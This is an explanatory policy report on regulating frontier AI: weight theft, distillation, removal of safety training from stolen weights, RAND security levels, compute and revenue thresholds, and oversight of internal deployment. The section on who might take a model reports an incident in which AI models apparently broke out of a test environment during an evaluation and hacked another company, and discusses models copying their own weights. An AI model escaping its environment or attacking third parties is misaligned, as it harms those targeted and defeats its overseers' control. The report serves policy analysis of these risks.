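# Regulating advanced AI: how to prevent the theft of models and require oversight of their development

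## What regulation is meant to prevent, and the tools it has

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and government programmes that apply to frontier models and the companies that develop them. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Governments regulate AI for many reasons, including privacy and consumer protection, but a separate group of rules concerns control over the models themselves. These rules aim to prevent people from stealing a powerful model and using it without the developer's restrictions. They also aim to prevent a company from building or using such a model when nobody outside can check what the company is doing.

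The two failures are connected. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and that a thief can steal a model before its release. A developer may therefore lose a model before anyone knows how important it was to protect.

### How developers train a model

These models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) used the word for all the numbers a model learns in training, which is its usual meaning in policy.

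Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text, often with images and audio. The network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. By the end, the weights contain knowledge that no engineer wrote in by hand.

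Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Laws and proposals commonly set a threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform that many, and 30,000 such chips would take about three months. Real training runs are on that scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training that lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

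Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether or not the result is helpful. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning), and rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a nerve agent. Finally, the developer surrounds the model with ordinary software: user accounts, usage logs, and filters that block harmful requests and answers.

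### What a thief can do with the weights

The safeguards are in two places, and a thief gets past them in different ways. The filters, logs and accounts run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't take them along. RAND found that a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the network's design to run the copy, and the structure of the weights may reveal that design. RAND estimated that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, reportedly cost $78 million.

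A copy of a model's weights keeps the refusals the model learned, but whoever has the copy can train them away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments that did this. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Doing this to today's frontier models may well cost more, but the price would have to rise about a millionfold to match the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch.

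A developer can make this harder by keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data. The resulting model was over ten times as resistant to relearning that material as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Filtering helps when the danger comes from knowledge the model can do without, but it helps less with programming skill, which both paying customers and attackers want.

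Model weights have leaked before, and nobody can recall copies once they are posted online. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

The same is true when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. A malicious user can do anything with those weights that a thief could do with a stolen copy. Many governments and companies still favour open release because it supports research, lowers costs and keeps power from concentrating in a few firms. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act later.

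Open release also limits what security can achieve. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months. If that gap holds, guarding a closed model's weights gives a few months before anyone can download something comparable. The benefit of security should be measured by that delay, which may be very valuable, for instance to defenders who are patching software.

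### Insights and distillation

A thief could steal algorithmic insights instead of weights. These are the methods and know-how that make training work, such as a better network design or a recipe for post-training. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains why they are harder to guard. Weights take up terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few monitored servers. An insight may be in code, in a slide deck and in several researchers' heads at once, and someone could explain some of the most valuable ones in a phone call.

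Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, along with some clues to how the developer made it. A stolen insight doesn't provide a working model, but it improves every model its new owner trains afterwards, if the owner has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival using two-year-old methods needs about eight times the compute for the same result, and stolen know-how could close much of that gap.

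Distillation means training a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which copies ability without taking the teacher's file or the method used to make it. The copier can buy ordinary access to the teacher, collect its answers and fine-tune the student on them. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes later work that produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can shorten the time others take to catch up. It is legally awkward because the developer sold the answers to a customer and no one broke in.

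### Who might take a model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 RAND study, identifies 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Attackers range from opportunistic criminals after money to state operations with very large resources. RAND grades protection by the attackers it can withstand, from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

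Insiders already have access that outsiders must gain, and they can also leak information by accident. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that exploiting people and sloppy procedures was highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, and that the dangers included casual conversations and conference talks.

The least familiar possibility is that a model copies its own weights to a machine outside the company. A developer that lets a model write code and launch jobs on internal servers has given it much of the access an employee has. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Escaping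 from a test environment is easier than moving terabytes of weights to someone else's chips and running them there. But the incident casts some doubt on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control.

### Development that nobody outside can check

One form of development without oversight is a training run that no authority knows about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a regulator must establish that the law covers a developer before it can demand information, but the developer is withholding the facts that would establish this, such as the training compute and what the model can do. Users, journalists and rival companies may raise an alarm about a model on sale, but they don't encounter one that stays inside the company. A duty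 to register helps with developers who obey it. To find the others, an authority has to look for physical and commercial traces, such as chips and cloud contracts.

In the other form, the developer is well known, but outsiders don't know what it is doing with its best model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. In April 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote that this practice appeared to be ungoverned. Several laws have touched on it since, but outsiders still see little of it.

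The model a company uses internally may also be riskier than the one it sells. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may be able to change experimental code or start training runs. Companies use these systems to build their successors, so internal decisions affect later public models, yet no outsider reviews them. Regulators do oversee internal work in other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must show regulators their trial plans before testing begins.

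OpenAI reported the July incident to the public and to the European Commission's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published by LawAI, a legal research organisation. But the incident happened during an evaluation, so a reporting duty that begins only at deployment might not have covered it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has argued that voluntary company reports have proved insufficient, and wants compulsory incident reports, power to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

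Developers reply that a rule broad enough to catch risky internal use could also burden many ordinary experiments, because a model that helps to write training code is being used and tested at the same time. They also argue that disclosure can expose trade secrets and even make theft easier, since any examiner who learns how a company trains its models might leak that information. Kwon and Casper accept that a broad rule could burden ordinary experiments, but add that a narrow one would leave loopholes. The risk of leaks seems to favour having a few well-vetted examiners over having none.

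### Four questions for every rule

Any rule against these failures has to settle whom it covers, what they must do, who checks, and what happens if they don't comply. A weak answer to one of these questions can undo good answers to the rest. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would cover developers of advanced systems for use in interstate or foreign commerce. They would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and even weights on request, and the department would do the checking. These duties are strong, but the bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful system internally for years, in violation of the bill, without ever facing the ban.

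The table describes the available tools in general terms. Some are law in at least one jurisdiction, and others are only proposals. Coverage thresholds, such as 10^26 operations, don't have their own row because they determine what many of the other tools cover. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing catastrophic risks, securing model weights and deciding on release.

| Tool | Whom it covers | What they owe | Who checks | What follows a breach |
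|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Developers that hold covered weights | Protection up to a set level | An agency or outside assessor | Fines, or loss of a contract or licence |
| Criminal and trade-secret law | Anyone who might take weights or secrets | Not to take or use them | Prosecutors, courts and the injured company | Prison, fines or damages |
| Export licences | Anyone who sends controlled weights abroad or shares them with foreign nationals at home | Permission beforehand | The export authority | Fines, prison or loss of export rights |
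| Registration, safety frameworks, incident reports | Large developers | Filings, a published framework, prompt reports | The regulator that receives them | Fines |
| Audits and resident examiners | Large developers | Access to records, staff and systems | Independent auditors or government examiners | Adverse findings, then enforcement |
| Government testing, licences, emergency orders | Developers of particular models | Access for testers, and approval where the law demands it | Government testers | Refusal of a licence, or an order to stop |
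| Chip and cloud controls | Chip sellers and cloud companies | Licences for sales, checks on who the customer is | The export authority or another agency | Fines or a ban on trade |
| Detection of undeclared training | Developers that avoid registration | The duties they have avoided | Investigators with chip, power and cloud records | Investigation and penalties |

### The law in December 2026

Binding rules exist in the EU and in some US states. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a code of practice details how its signatories are to meet them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The US federal scheme, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Several bills are before Congress, but any that do not pass before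 this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them under a new Democratic majority in the Senate. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, expect AI to be among that majority's most important issues: in exit polls at the midterm elections, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

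## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

Legislators want frontier AI laws to cover a handful of developers and exempt the thousands of companies, universities and hobbyists that also train models. They separate the two groups with thresholds, which can be based on training compute, a developer's revenue or spending, a model's capabilities, or the company as a whole. Any threshold will misclassify some developers because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sorts developers into only two groups.

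### The thresholds in current law

The EU AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider then has extra duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

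California's SB 53 sorts developers into two levels. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must do much more, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

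A bill in Congress would largely displace all of them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party. In early September the bill was still before the two House committees where it started, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below.

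| Law and tier | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | Over 10^25 (presumption) | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| SB 53, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
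| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Bill |

The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report serious incidents and publish information about the frontier models it releases. Large developers would also have to register, have a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety measures.

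The gap between the first two tiers is wide. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. That would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, so a well-funded start-up could become a frontier developer long before it spent $1 billion.

### Counting the operations

Engineers can estimate the compute of pre-training from N, the number of parameters (weights) that the network uses for each token, and D, the number of training tokens. Running a token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or 4N. That makes about 6N operations per token, or roughly 6 × N × D in total. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so N counts just these "active" parameters.

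Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 4% below the American threshold. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. If post-training adds 10%, the total is 1.056 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow.

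A model this close to the threshold may fall on either side of it depending on which compute the developer counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether the count should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the work lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Suppose the developer in the example had a model of the same size write 10 trillion of the training tokens. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, so this comes to 8 × 10^24. Adding it to pre-training gives 1.04 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold before post-training begins. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions neither synthetic data nor failed runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, and companies to arrange their training to finish just below the threshold. A single federal definition would remove the differences between states, but companies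 could still arrange their training this way.

Developers can also build a very capable model without a very large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and giving a model more compute when it answers. The first three make it unclear whose compute counts. If a company adds 5 × 10^25 operations to someone else's open-weight model that took 9 × 10^25, the finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 in total, but the company performed only about a third of that. Courts could read the FRONTIER Act as counting either the total or only the company's share.

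Current thresholds all miss the fourth method because they count only the compute used to train a model, not inference, the compute used to run it. This became important in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

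### Better algorithms and a fixed number

A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve, even if compute is measured perfectly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. They then estimated that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year, faster than the earlier estimate of a halving every eight months.

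At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute required would fall below the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months. A developer that always stays just below 10^26 operations could in two years build a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations now.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to watch the leading developers, the threshold should rise as they use more compute, or it will cover more and more ordinary companies. If the aim is to cover every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because each year smaller training runs will be able to produce such models. Much of the disagreement over thresholds seems to come from people having different aims.

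New evidence suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high for either aim. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Some of the models may still have used more than 10^26 operations, and another commenter there guessed that the largest ones had.

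Under the laws that set the threshold at 10^26 operations, one model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer, but many of the duties then apply only to models above it. A large developer's safety framework under the FRONTIER Act must cover each of its frontier models but may leave out its other models. The bill also defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model, so if a thief copied a leading model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, the developer would not have to report the theft as unauthorised access to weights. A rival that reached the same capability without ever crossing 10^26 would have no duties under the bill.

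The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, as in the EU. A draft bill circulating in Congress in October, reportedly written by Anthropic, would do this. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later added that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that the costs would favour well-funded laboratories over small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

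Kaplan's disclosure weakens the first of these points, since some frontier models were evidently within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. The concern about small companies is more convincing, because 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many start-ups can afford. A low compute threshold probably needs a second test to exempt them, and legislators have usually based that test on money.

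### Revenue and spending

Revenue and spending are practical tests because companies already keep accounts, auditors already check them, and officials don't need to understand how training works. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training compute cost at least $100 million. SB 53 uses revenue instead, and developers must meet both revenue and spending tests to fall into the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

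A revenue test, however, would miss a developer that sells nothing. A laboratory could spend $5 billion of its investors' money over three years, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and use it only inside the company to speed up its own research, without having any customers. This is plausible, since the start-up Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in 2024 and 2025 on a plan to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system.

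Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory in this example would be a frontier developer. It would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of its weights or a loss of control over the model, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the laboratory would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Failing to report could cost it up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order restricting the model's development or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

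But the laboratory would not be a *large* frontier developer, because that status depends on revenue as well as spending. It would therefore not have to write a safety framework, undergo an audit, register, hire a verification organisation, or produce quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. It wouldn't have to publish a report on the model either, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others. The remaining duties take effect only after something has gone wrong and the laboratory has noticed it. The emergency power is of little use against a laboratory that never had to register, unless officials learn of the danger some other way.

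A few details of the bill could change this result. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a research unit inside a profitable group would probably count as large. However, the definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", and a literal reader might leave out a parent that owns the laboratory directly. The bill also doesn't define "gross revenues". If interest counts, a laboratory with $2 billion in the bank at 4% would pass the $50 million test on its $80 million of annual interest, without selling anything. The bill covers only models "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce, and a secretive laboratory might argue that its internal model isn't covered, but courts usually read such phrases broadly and would probably reject that argument.

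SB 53 leaves a similar gap. The same laboratory would have to report incidents in California, but it would not face the law's fines, which apply only to large frontier developers. Its lack of revenue wouldn't matter under the EU AI Act, which has no financial threshold. It is less clear how the Act treats a model used only inside the company. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo's finding that the Act covers internal systems, with narrow exceptions, but adds that the duties for these systems remain undeveloped in practice.

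Dropping the revenue test from the FRONTIER Act would close the gap with little added burden on small firms. The best argument for the test is that it protects young companies from paperwork, but that is hard to apply to a company that has spent $1 billion on AI, and the Act's spending test already protects the rest. A California bill introduced on December 8, 2026, has no revenue test. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

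### Measured capability

If the danger comes from a model's capabilities, the most natural test is to measure them directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Such a definition adjusts automatically as AI improves, and it would cover o1-mini or an efficient Claude model regardless of their training compute.

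A legal threshold based on how a model's capabilities compare with those of rival models can't be applied until the model exists, whereas a developer knows its planned compute before training starts. Coverage would also depend on what rivals had achieved, including in unreleased models, so a company might not know whether the law applied to it. Most benchmarks also stop distinguishing between good models within a few years or even months, which is why Ho and colleagues built their common scale.

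Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This could do real harm, because governments still depend on companies for most of what they know about these abilities. It is an argument against using capability to decide which developers are covered. It is a weaker argument against using capability to decide what an already covered developer must do next, because the law can require that developer to test for dangerous abilities.

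Some researchers hope for a measure that will stay useful longer than benchmarks do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories voluntarily pace development by setting common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A legislator could also use pretraining loss to set a threshold, but it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A threshold based on loss would treat them as equals. Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

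### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build AI models instead of trying to identify which models are dangerous. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. Because planned spending counts, the rules can cover a new laboratory before it has trained anything.

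Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a safe financial product can turn risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same once it is made. But an AI company may alter a model every few weeks, combine it with others, or run dozens of small models together as one system, and a rule about individual models will miss what the combination can do.

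Placing duties on the company also suits the problem of theft, because a company can lose a valuable algorithmic insight, or hire a spy, without any particular model being involved. These duties could cover how the company vets staff and guards its research, which duties attached only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations do not.

A spending threshold also has weaknesses. Better algorithms make it less effective, as they do a compute threshold. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a training effort that costs $1 billion now might cost about $170 million next year. The threshold also misses small teams with unusually efficient methods and anyone who starts from stolen weights, and it depends on what a company records as AI research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators would have to revise the figure, but expect revisions to be less frequent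 because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models.

Kaplan's statement gives their case some support. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, yet still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if compute matters mainly for running the many experiments that lead to better algorithms. If so, a company's total research compute would be a better measure of its position than the size of any one training run, and a law could use that total to determine which companies it covers.

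Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed design, in which the rules cover a company if one of its models crosses a threshold, and the duties then apply to its activities generally. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly follow this design. They cover a company that has at least one large model and enough money, but many of the duties still concern only its frontier models.

### Compute as a first filter

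Despite these problems, legislators keep returning to compute because it is a measure that is available early and hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons that recur in the literature: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that the burden is small because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) stresses that a compute threshold lets a government step in before a dangerous capability appears. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), proposals for international treaties also use compute limits, with bans that start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27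 operations.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that US policy now tries to control compute itself, rather than using it as a rough indicator of danger. They say this misses, for example, the small models, with only millions of parameters, that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware, and a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. These are good reasons not to treat a compute threshold as a general defence against military AI, but they are weaker objections to SB 53 or the EU's rules, which cover general-purpose models and leave targeting software to other laws.

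Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on the compute figures that developers report, and none has an independent technical way to check them. A company that reports 9.6 × 10^25 operations but leaves out its post-training compute would be hard to catch.

A compute threshold therefore works best when little depends on its exact value. If crossing a low threshold only required a developer to send the regulator a short notice, a start-up covered by mistake would lose almost nothing, and fewer capable models would escape notice by falling just below it. The regulator could then use spending and measured capability to decide which developers must meet the more expensive requirements. The American laws impose more than a short notice on developers above the threshold, so their drafters had to set it high, and efficient frontier models now fall below it.

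### Who may change the number

In the EU, Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The article contains no formula for these updates. Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. On Kaplan's figures, that change would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the automatic presumption.

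In California, only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

The FRONTIER Act would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for the thresholds, who would review them at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency and to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If efficiency gains let developers train dangerous models with less computation, the Under Secretary would need to lower the threshold to cover them, but would have no power to do so. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train would take one thirty-sixth as many after a two-year review period.

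A good reason for the restriction is that an agency able to lower its own threshold could extend its authority to companies that Congress never meant to regulate. A start-up planning a training run would also have to guess what the threshold will be next year. Compute rules change easily with politics, as Gupta and Reddie's history shows. The Commerce Department issued a framework for exports of chips and model weights in January 2025, and within four months a new administration had announced its withdrawal. But the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. If the federal threshold turned out to be too high, a state probably could not impose these duties on developers below it, and they would stay exempt until Congress passed another law.

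## How much security it takes to protect a model

A law that requires developers to protect their model weights has to specify which attackers the protection must withstand. Measures that stop a hobbyist won't stop a foreign intelligence service, and the ones that might would change how a company works every day. The usual scale for these differences comes from the 2024 RAND study, which matches five levels of security to five classes of attacker.

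### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies. They first sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. The weakest class consists of amateurs, including hackers who try the same attack on thousands of targets. The second consists of professional hackers who make a moderate effort, and the third of criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and the top states can run more than 100 of these a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations that the most capable states make their top priority. The same state can fall into the fourth or fifth class, depending on how much it wants a particular model.

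RAND listed 38 kinds of attack. Fifteen are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, defeating the system that controls access, or avoiding that system altogether, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine. Five are specific to AI, such as distillation. The other 18 rely on eavesdropping, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and employees who have been bribed, blackmailed or planted. For most of the 38, RAND found evidence that someone had already carried out such an attack.

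The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely one operation of each class was to succeed with each kind of attack against an average technology company. Eight kinds of attack were probably beyond the three weaker classes but within reach of states, so a company could defend itself well against criminals and still have no defence against these eight. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states, whose best operations rarely become public.

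Finally, RAND assigned defences to security levels. If an attack is feasible for criminal syndicates but not for less capable hackers, the defence against it belongs to SL3, the level meant to stop syndicates. Each level includes all the defences in the levels below it.

RAND offers these lists as benchmarks and warns against treating them as a complete standard. A company could adopt nearly every measure for SL4 and still lose its weights because it left one out. Strong network security, for example, does not protect against an employee who takes a bribe.

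### What each level adds

| Level | People | Buildings | Hardware | Networks and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic security training for new staff | A cloud provider's data centres | Modern devices that block malicious code | Multifactor login, access logs, software updates |
| SL2 | Regular training for everyone, security staff always available, outside reviews | Guarded data centres, logged visitors | Encrypted disks, physical security keys for sensitive access | Weights only on servers, encrypted in transit, with copies monitored |
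| SL3 | An insider-threat programme, an elite outside team to test defences | Frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Dedicated machines for weights | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors, specialists in state attackers | More guards, a ban on devices near the weights | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing | Isolated storage, four independent layers |
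| SL5 | Supervision of everyone with access, protection for executives and key staff | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence | Formally verified key components, exceptionally reliable suppliers | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The first two levels are good practice for any technology company. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

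At SL3 the defender has to assume that the attacker is already inside, either as an employee or with an employee's stolen access. Researchers can still run and study a model, but only through software that makes it hard to copy the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authority to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting the number that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces make access easier to restrict, because researchers who can run experiments through them have less need for the weights themselves.

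At SL4, the most important protections no longer rely on software, because states may know of flaws in it that nobody else has found. One of SL4's main measures is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. In 2024 the experts strongly favoured it, but it wasn't yet ready for everyday use with large models.

The number of independent security layers doubles from SL3 to SL4, and again at SL5. Suppose a state's hackers have a 70% chance of getting through any one layer. They would get through two layers 49% of the time, four layers 24% of the time, and eight layers about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the layers are independent, which they aren't if a thief can get past all eight by compromising one administrator who can switch them off.

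RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Off-the-shelf products could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state, and companies need such a connection to sell access to their models. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold a model's weights and let customers use the model without exposing the weights. It also expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

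### A limit on outgoing data

Most defences try to keep intruders away from the weights. A cap on outgoing data still works after an intruder has reached them. The developer keeps the weights on an isolated group of machines and fits the outgoing connection with hardware that lets through only a fixed amount of data. This works because a frontier model takes up terabytes, while its answers are mostly short text.

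If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out takes

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 200 days

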